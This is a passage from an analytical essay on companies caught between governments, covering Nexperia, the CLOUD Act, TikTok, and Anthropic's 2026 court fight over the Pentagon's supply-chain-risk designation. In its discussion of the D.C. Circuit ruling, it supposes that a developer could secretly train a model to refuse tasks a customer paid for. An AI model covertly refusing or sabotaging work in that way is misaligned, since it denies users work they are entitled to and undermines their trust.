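Oil companies faced a similar problem during the Arab embargo, although Washington never ordered them to defy it. On 21 October 1973 Saudi Arabia told Aramco, which American companies still mostly owned, to stop shipping oil to the United States and other listed countries. Medina Publishing's *John Kemp of Reuters recalls the oil embargo of ’73* (2014) quotes the memoirs of Aramco's chief executive, Frank Jungers. He had to certify that each barrel reached its intended destination, and Aramco set up a small team to check every shipment. The Saudis made a secret exception for the US Navy, which was running out of jet fuel.

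By February 1974 American imports of Arab oil had fallen from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000, according to *The Reckoning*, a chapter of Sampson's history of the big oil companies. This cut total American supplies by 7.4 per cent. The companies could in theory have brought in much more oil from Iran, which had not joined the boycott, but they did not dare to favour the United States over their other customers. The United States, home to most of the big companies, lost a somewhat larger share of its oil than other countries did.

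Britain's prime minister, Edward Heath, summoned the heads of Shell and BP to his country house on the day that Aramco received its orders, and insisted that they not cut supplies to Britain. They answered that they would risk expropriation if they treated their foreign customers unfairly. Heath was especially angry with Sir Eric Drake of BP, because the government owned half of the company. Drake said he could obey only if Heath told him in writing which other countries should receive less oil, and Heath backed down.

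Heath had considerable legal power over BP, but he could use it only by openly taking oil from Britain's allies. The oil-producing states could end the companies' concessions without that difficulty, and they had already shown they would put up with a diplomatic crisis. Asking for the order in writing worked for Drake because it moved the blame to the person giving the order.

The companies also weakened the embargo without breaking it. The Arab embargo covered the Netherlands, so Shell trebled its Dutch deliveries from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, and the Dutch suffered no more than the average country. Sampson quotes the Harvard professor Robert Stobaugh's judgement that the companies "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent". They could do this because one country's oil can replace another's. An AI developer that loses a data centre in one country can similarly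 serve its customers from another, but not if its home government bans the model itself.

### How Nexperia came apart

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its home is the Netherlands, where it has its headquarters. China is one of its hosts, because Nexperia finishes many of its chips there, and is also the home of Wingtech, which bought Nexperia in 2018. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) describes how three governments and a court took action within nine days in the autumn of 2025.

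| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | United States | Export restrictions spread to companies at least half owned by firms on an American blacklist, which included Wingtech |
| 30 September | Dutch government | Nexperia needed permission to move parts of the company, dismiss executives or take certain other decisions |
| 4 October | China | Nexperia's Chinese sites could no longer export certain finished parts |
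| 7 October | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an administrator |

The Dutch minister used an emergency law that no government had invoked since 1952. The law let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The government later accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. It also stressed that the court had acted separately, at the request of members of the company's own board (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025*, 2025).

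Nexperia split, although it could in principle have obeyed both governments, since the Dutch government restricted its management decisions and the Chinese government restricted its exports. Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reports that on 18 October the Chinese unit told employees to take instructions only from local managers. In November head office complained in a second *Update on company developments* (2025) that the Chinese entities were refusing to pay for wafers (the discs that the factories cut into chips). It also accused them of misappropriating the corporate seals and telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts.

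Nexperia's two halves blamed each other for the shortage. The Chinese unit said head office had interrupted its wafer supply, while head office claimed it had kept shipping throughout October and that the unit had enough stock for months. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production.

China relaxed its export ban after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch government suspended its own order in November, but the company remained split. Nexperia (2026) said the following August that it still had no control over the Chinese entities. That month, a court in Dongguan, China, froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million) belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026).

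By November 2026 the Dutch and Chinese courts were in direct conflict. The Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and forbade it to use a recent ruling there to block Nexperia's plans, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Most of the orders carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million each and €300 million in total. If Wingtech ignored one of these orders, the fine would reach €100 million after 20 days and then stop growing. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and says the Amsterdam ruling has no legal effect in China.

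The 1982 dispute between France and the United States, which were allies, ended when one of them gave way. In the Nexperia dispute, each government kept control of the part of the company it could reach. Nexperia's head office is now adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the Chinese plants. Court-appointed officials have also warned that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company because of export controls in several countries where it does business. So the company can't easily escape the conflict by choosing one owner or one government.

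### Demands for data and orders to stop trading

American law can also create conflicts over data. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress then changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court, which dismissed it as moot in April 2018.

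The new law, the CLOUD Act, requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. Investigators still need a warrant or another valid legal demand. The provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change the demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would risk breaking the law of a country with a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. For other countries, the provider depends on an American judge choosing to give weight to the foreign law.

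European data protection law, by contrast, generally does not recognise a foreign court's demand for personal data unless an international agreement supports it, although it can allow transfers on other grounds. A company that breaks the transfer rules can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A provider with European customers may therefore risk a large fine in Europe if it complies with a US demand for data, and contempt of court in the United States if it refuses.

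The CLOUD Act deals only with evidence. A government that wants to end a service uses sanctions or export controls, and the European Union has a blocking statute against some of these measures. The statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, which deal with Cuba and Iran. It also prevents European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue for their losses. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would do serious damage.

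The EU updated the annex in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. Many European companies, including the oil company Total, abandoned their Iranian business anyway because they had more to lose in the United States.

One dispute over the statute began in November 2018, when a German subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank with a branch in Hamburg. The Telekom group earned about half of its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may normally end such a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company is obeying the American sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive. The court also accepted that forcing a company to keep a customer could be disproportionate if the economic losses were too great.

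A European subsidiary of an American AI developer would fall under the blocking statute, because the EU treats any company incorporated there as European, whoever owns it. However, the statute's annex, as updated in 2018, does not list American export controls in general, so the statute would not have forbidden such a subsidiary to obey the directive against Anthropic.

### What Microsoft promised Europe

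Companies try to reassure foreign customers by setting up local subsidiaries, storing data in the customer's country (data residency), letting a local firm run the cloud, or promising to fight foreign orders in court. Microsoft has tried all of these in Europe.

On 30 April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced commitments to Europe. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee the company's European data centres. If any government ordered Microsoft to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, the company would promptly contest the order in court, and it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments. Microsoft would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if it lost the case.

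Microsoft could keep its promise to sue, lose the case and then switch off the service. An order can also take effect at once, while a lawsuit can take years, so the customer loses the service in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. Dresser's experience suggests that American judges may be reluctant to do so in a dispute over foreign policy.

The code in Switzerland would be more useful, since using it doesn't depend on winning in court. But a partner would also need machines, security updates and people who know how to run a very large cloud. If the partner was American-owned or relied heavily on American suppliers, the US government could threaten it too.

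Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry on 10 June 2025. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without the French government's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that this had never happened. He said Microsoft would resist requests it thought unfounded and comply with legally valid ones.

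His answer was consistent with Smith's promise to contest orders. Smith had never claimed to be out of American reach, and the testimony made that limit clear. The European board is limited in the same way. Its members may refuse to cooperate with an American order, but they can't stop engineers in the United States who have access to the systems from carrying it out.

The promise to keep Europe's cloud running may also do little to protect an individual customer. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Both statements can be true, and together they suggest that a government can cut off one person without ordering a company to close a data centre.

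A locally owned cloud offers more protection. Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini, was set up to run Microsoft's software in its own data centres for French public bodies and other sensitive customers. The CLOUD Act gives American investigators no obvious way to obtain data that only Bleu controls. They would have to reach Bleu through any business it has in the United States or persuade a French court to help. But Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates, so it is better protected against a demand for data than against a long American ban on supplying it with software.

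### TikTok and the demand for separation

The United States was the host government in the case of TikTok, whose owner, ByteDance, has its headquarters in Beijing. American officials feared that China could order ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or change which videos they saw.

TikTok first offered to store American users' data in the United States and accept outside supervision. It moved the data to servers run by Oracle, an American company, and created a separate American unit to look after the data. TikTok said it had spent about $1.5 billion on this by early 2023. The US government decided that this was not enough, because ByteDance would still develop the recommendation algorithm and officials doubted that anyone could check all of its code.

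In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting services in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. President Trump postponed enforcement several times, and the parties completed a deal on 22 January 2026.

A new joint venture took over protecting Americans' data, moderating content and securing the algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each received 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's limit of 20. The venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, but the technology came from ByteDance, which also kept the advertising and online shopping businesses. Some members of Congress therefore questioned whether the separation was complete.

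China's export controls of 2020 also kept ByteDance from freely transferring the algorithm to American buyers. If a host government demanded the same separation from an American AI developer, the developer would probably need the US government's permission to transfer its weights. The host would also need a market that the developer was unwilling to lose, and few countries have one as valuable as America's.

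### Which devices would keep a model running

When a developer serves a model from abroad, protecting data and protecting the service are largely separate. The table assumes an American developer with foreign customers.

| Device | Against an American demand for data | Against an American order to stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored in the host country | Little, if the developer still controls the data | None |
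| Local subsidiary of the developer | Some, if the parent can't obtain the data | Little, if the model or the staff who run it are abroad |
| Promise to contest orders | Delay, and perhaps a narrower demand | Useful only if a court suspends the order |
| Local company stores the data but sends questions to the developer's model | Good for the stored data, weak for the questions | None |
| Local company runs its own copy of the weights | Good, if the developer has no remote access | The model can continue, without updates |

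Encryption does little to change this. A hospital can encrypt its files and keep the key, so the storage company can't hand over readable copies. But a model normally has to work on readable text, and whoever controls the machine may be able to see it. Special chips can shield data while a model processes it, but they can't stop the developer from switching the model off.

A model could keep running after an order to stop service only if a local copy of its weights runs independently of the developer. If the software needs regular authorisation from the developer's servers, the developer can still disable it. A copy that the developer's own staff operate in a local data centre, as OpenAI's do in Abu Dhabi, could also be shut down, because the order would bind those staff.

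Even an independent operator would not be free of American law. If the United States treated the weights as an American-origin item, it could threaten an operator abroad that kept using them. Much like Dresser's French subsidiary, the operator would already have the technology but still want to buy more American supplies. If it needed American chips, it might well stop using the weights unless its own government forced it to continue.

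Host governments are poorly prepared to force a developer to keep a model available. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the market but gives it no comparable power to keep one available. A government would need an emergency power like the one France used in 1982, and something on its own territory to requisition. Taking over a sales office, as a French court took over Fruehauf's subsidiary, would give it control of some contracts and employees but not of a model running in Virginia.

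Customers who choose a closed model over an open-weight one can only prepare for losing access to it. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to make continuity plans that cover AI models becoming unavailable, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A hospital or ministry would need to test its work on a second model beforehand, since prompts and software that suit one model often need changes for another.

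## When a company refuses its home government

A company facing conflicting demands from two governments can sometimes use one as an excuse for disobeying the other, but it has no such excuse when only its home government makes the demand. Whether it can still refuse depends on what it has at home: courts that will hear its case, other customers, loyal investors and staff, public support, or a product that the state can't quickly get elsewhere.

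Refusing to sell is also easier than disobeying an order. Anthropic complied with the export directive of June 2026 within hours, because disobedience could have brought criminal penalties. Earlier that year it had turned down new terms from a customer, the US defence department, and no law obliged it to accept them.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agencies had distrusted the company before the dispute. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

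The terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits once the department had a copy of the model on its systems, because the company could not see what staff asked the model, change it or switch it off.

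In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over a new military AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without a human in control. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a lawful use might still be an abuse. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

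Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and from anyone who worked with his department, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

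### The designation and the order to federal agencies

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that relied on it six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

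Taken literally, that would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. It might also have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, from supplying Anthropic with the computing power it depends on.

The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower, keeping Anthropic's products out of the department's sensitive systems and contractors' work on them. Hegseth relied on two laws that let him exclude suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate such systems. According to Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026), no American company had received this designation before, and the usual targets were Chinese telecoms companies such as Huawei.

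Agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and Treasury staff lost access within a week. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close". Michael was the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic.

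### Two courts and opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her 17 days later. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains that Anthropic was then shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

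Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. Her best evidence was Michael's four-page memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. The memorandum also warned of back doors, but the government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model already on military systems. It also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

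The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department thought it had paid for, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority thought Anthropic could shape a future Claude, even if it couldn't alter the current one, because it trains the model and supplies new versions.

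Much of the disagreement in the Washington case concerned the words "otherwise manipulate." The law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that manipulation must involve malice, like sabotage, but the majority held that it need not. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think a supplier became such a risk through "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own limits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

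The majority's concern about future versions was reasonable, since a developer could secretly train a model to refuse certain tasks. But the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, and any other AI company could also train a model this way. Anthropic differed from the others in that the department no longer trusted it. If a loss of trust is enough to make a company a supply chain risk, the law reaches very far. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become one by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection.

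The two courts also interpreted the week's events differently. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit saw "no causal connection" and thought the officials had reacted to failed negotiations. The timing fits either account, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both his answer in the negotiation and a public criticism. The wording of Michael's memorandum makes Lin's account more convincing, but the two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand.

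| Measure against Anthropic | Whom it affected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using its products | All federal agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation and approved an injunction against agencies' carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Every military contractor | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the defence procurement law | The Pentagon's national security systems and their suppliers | Lin struck it down |
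| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The Pentagon and contractors' work for it | In force after the D.C. Circuit's ruling |

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports its argument that the case raises no broad legal question.

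Full courts rarely agree to such requests. But Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by 4 December.

### Who decides how the military uses AI

The government's best argument is that the armed forces should answer to a president chosen by voters, not to Amodei, whom nobody elected. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". If every supplier of satellites, missiles and software set its own list of forbidden uses, soldiers would fight under private rules that no legislature had approved.

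A practical version of this argument is that a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

The department also denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic had refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. If he was right, the two sides were arguing mainly about who should have the final say. Anthropic could answer that a ban on things the department did not plan to do would have restricted it very little.

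Anthropic did not claim a right to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular one. Michael complained in a memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, but Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection.

On autonomous weapons, Anthropic resembled an engine maker that won't certify its engine above a certain altitude. The comparison fits surveillance less well, because besides saying that Claude would do the job badly, Amodei made a political judgement that some uses would damage democracy even if Claude did them well.

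He had some reason to make it. The executive branch usually decides first whether its own surveillance is lawful, often in secret, and years may pass before a court examines the programme. A promise to follow the law therefore gives outsiders less protection than it seems to. But Congress could fix this weakness for every supplier, while Anthropic's contract would have restricted only the department's use of Claude.

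The principle that elected governments should decide military use is sound, but it doesn't justify everything the administration did. It entitles the department to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from OpenAI, which Lin never questioned. It gives no reason to stop a company that makes boots for the army from buying Claude. If Congress thinks the military must have a particular company's product, it can pass a law that compels the sale. Hegseth threatened to use such a law but didn't.

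Michael has since described the disagreement more broadly. On CNBC on 20 November, he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to the court record, Anthropic refused two uses after offering to drop most other restrictions.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size, since its main Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. It is unclear whether that agreement has ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated them.

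Losses among other customers could have been much larger. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

Anthropic told the District Court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. It had a reason to estimate high, since it was asking for an injunction. Lin's rulings stopped most of the measures, but the company still says it has lost billions in business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report based on Reuters and Al Jazeera, notes that this is Anthropic's own figure and that no court has confirmed it.

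Other business seems to have more than made up for the damage. Prospect reports that Anthropic took market share from OpenAI in 2026 and probably won some customers by standing up to the government. It gives no numbers, though, and Anthropic's popular programming tools could explain the growth just as well.

The dispute did not deter investors either. On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in a listing before. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about 0.25 per cent of that. The shares closed at $97.17. By the next morning, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, they were trading at about $87.63. Nobody can tell how much of the fall he caused, but Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, complained that it was the wrong day for the interview.

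Meanwhile, the government kept using the company's models. According to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC, the Pentagon used them to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In April, according to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies' use of it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". By November he said the department did not use Claude for "war activities", which did not rule out other uses.

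The dispute also had effects abroad, though they did not clearly help Anthropic. Prospect argues that it encouraged other governments to build their own AI, probably on downloadable Chinese models. Its examples range from Ireland to Israel, but it names no government that sought to work with Anthropic because of the dispute. A foreign ministry that admired the company's stand would still have been buying from a supplier subject to American law.

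### Jack Ma and Ant Group

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, had much less protection. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a record. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, told an audience of senior officials and bankers in Shanghai that regulators were stifling innovation and that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong offering.

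Chinese officials had a serious financial argument as well as a grievance. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent on its own books, so banks and other investors would have borne most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. New draft rules required online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of loans they made jointly with banks. If that had applied to all its loans, Ant would have needed to fund about 510 billion yuan instead of 34 billion. Investors might reasonably have wanted to know this before they bought shares. But regulators had understood Ant's business for years and had approved the listing before Ma's speech.

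Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online shopping company he had co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and made Ant restructure under the central bank's supervision. He gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about 7 billion yuan that July. Neither company publicly challenged these measures in court.

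Ant needed the same regulators' permission to go public and their licences to lend. Its customers were mostly Chinese and could turn to state banks or to the rival payment service WeChat Pay. Ma had only criticised policy in a speech, much as Amodei often does, and had not refused an order.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had more power over a war than Anthropic has ever had. It switched on its Starlink satellite internet in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to depend on the service to communicate and direct drones. In September 2022, Ukraine wanted coverage near Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major escalation.

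Musk also said that American sanctions barred him from offering service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have switched it on if the president had ordered him to. The president gave no such order, so the Crimean episode shows a company refusing a foreign army while its own government stayed out of the decision. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage that month during a Ukrainian offensive around Kherson, though SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

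In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon in a letter that it could not keep paying for Starlink service in Ukraine indefinitely. Musk backed down after the letter became public in October, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract to buy Starlink for Ukraine. The contract gave American officials more say over the service they paid for and gave SpaceX a paying customer.

The department's stated fear about Anthropic applies more to SpaceX. SpaceX could turn off service in a particular area during a battle, whereas Anthropic could do nothing to a copy of Claude that the military already had. Yet officials responded to SpaceX's power by signing a contract with the company. No other company had a comparable network, and building one would have taken years.

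During a public quarrel with Musk in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk said SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which carries American astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to end. Neither side carried out its threat because each could badly hurt the other.

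| | Anthropic, 2026 | Ant Group, 2020 | SpaceX, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Refused two military uses | Its founder criticised regulators | Refused Ukraine coverage near Crimea |
| Home government's demand | Permission for every lawful use | None before the speech | No known order to extend coverage |
| Help from courts | Considerable, but one designation survived | None | Not needed |
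| Could the state replace it? | Mostly, with other American developers | Yes, with state banks and rival payment services | Not for years |
| Result | Lost much of its military business but listed its shares | Its share offering collapsed and its founder lost control | Won a military contract |

### Whether the United States had a "Jack Ma moment"

While Anthropic was negotiating over its June models, Wang and Gewirtz claimed that the US government was "skating close to its own Jack Ma moment". By this they meant a government harming a technology leader, seemingly out of spite, and so breaking its bargain with a fast-growing industry.

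The resemblance is strongest in how the punishment began. Amodei had criticised officials in public shortly before a planned share sale, and their response went far beyond what they needed to protect themselves. Lin's finding that they wanted to make a public example of the company supports the charge that they acted out of spite in the Pentagon dispute, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it. The public evidence doesn't settle the motive for the June directive, though Wang and Gewirtz treat it as part of the same pattern.

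The outcomes were very different. A judge suspended the broadest measures within weeks, and Anthropic completed a record share sale eight months after the designation. Wang and Gewirtz themselves expected the United States to suffer less than China and thought companies and officials would reach an understanding. That happened with the June directive, but the Pentagon dispute was still in court in December.

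They also point to the economic cost of the Chinese crackdown as a warning. They write that Alibaba's shares have lost around two-thirds of their value and that venture capital funding has collapsed. The crackdown surely caused some of this, but China also had long pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and growing tension with the United States. The American episode has not visibly reduced investment in AI.

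The effect on what companies dare to say is harder to see. Trade associations told the District Court that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and 38 people who work in AI said colleagues might stop openly debating the technology's dangers. If a company quietly gives up a restriction, there is no court record of it. Wang and Gewirtz were therefore right about the danger, but a comparison with Ant overstates what American officials managed to do.

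Wang and Gewirtz also blame AI executives for "doom trolling", by which they mean making alarming claims about AI without a plan to work with the government on the dangers. Even by that definition, the charge is unfair to Anthropic, which had proposed limits and briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company. But Anthropic's warnings did give its opponents material, and a Trump-aligned think tank quoted them in a brief against a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) describes in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

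### What protected Anthropic, and for how long

Anthropic's best protection was its other customers and investors, who made the loss of the Pentagon's business bearable. The company still refused the two uses in December 2026. But this protection depended on the courts. If Hegseth's ban on all dealings between contractors and Anthropic had taken effect, many of those customers, and perhaps Amazon, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

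Courts were good at limiting the punishment. Lin could stop officials from turning the rest of the economy against Anthropic, but she could not make the Pentagon want to use Claude. The government also needed to win only one of the two cases to keep the company out of military work.

Support from staff and the public mattered less. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. This support did not stop OpenAI from taking a Pentagon contract or persuade the majority in Washington. Public approval may have helped Anthropic recruit people and win customers, but there is no good measure of how much.

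Claude's abilities mainly delayed its removal. The Pentagon could not remove it overnight, so it set a six-month transition and kept using the model in a war. That gave other suppliers time to take over, whereas SpaceX's rivals could not replace SpaceX. Mythos made officials want to work with Anthropic again in April, but they would have less reason to if a competitor matched Mythos.

Anthropic could refuse to sell to its government on the government's terms and accept the consequences. But none of these protections prevented the June directive or gave the company a practical way to defy it.

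## Whether a company can move to another country

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it had to obey the export directive because its people, property and legal seat were in the United States. A company that dislikes its home government's orders might therefore consider moving abroad. Even if it stays, it may get better terms if officials believe it could leave, because they have to weigh each new demand against the taxes, jobs and technology the country would lose.

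The bank HSBC may have benefited from a threat to leave Britain. In April 2015 it announced a review of whether to move its headquarters out of London, partly because of a tax on banks' balance sheets that had cost it about $1.1 billion for 2014. In July the chancellor, George Osborne, who now runs OpenAI for Countries, promised to cut the rate by more than half by 2021 and then exempt banks' foreign operations. HSBC decided in February 2016 to stay. Other banks had also complained about the tax, and Osborne introduced a new tax on bank profits, so HSBC's review was probably only part of the reason for the cut.

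A company's threat to leave works only if the government believes that it could. Suppose a developer is worth 100 at home and would be worth 70 after a successful move. It would gain by leaving if a new rule cost it more than 30, so a government that wants to keep it should keep the cost below that. But suppose officials might block the move, and a failed attempt would leave the company worth only 20. If the rule costs 35, the company is worth 65 if it stays, and it should try to leave only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance, it would do better to stay, so the government could ignore its threat even though the move would probably succeed.

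### Legal seat, staff, computing power and weights

A company can move some parts of its business and leave others behind.

| What moves | What the home government loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Authority based on the company's nationality, and perhaps some tax | Power over the staff, machines and money still in the country |
| Staff | The power to search their offices, question them or arrest them | Some authority over its citizens abroad, and influence through family and property at home |
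| Computing power | The power to seize the machines or cut off their electricity | Claims based on the origin of the chips, and influence over replacements |
| Weights and other intellectual property | The power to stop a copy from running | Penalties for anyone who exported it unlawfully |

Moving its legal seat is usually the cheapest way for a company to relocate, but it does the least to free the company from its home government's control. ByteDance's parent company has its seat in the Cayman Islands, but the Chinese government still had a say in the sale of TikTok's algorithm because ByteDance's engineers and much of its business were in China.

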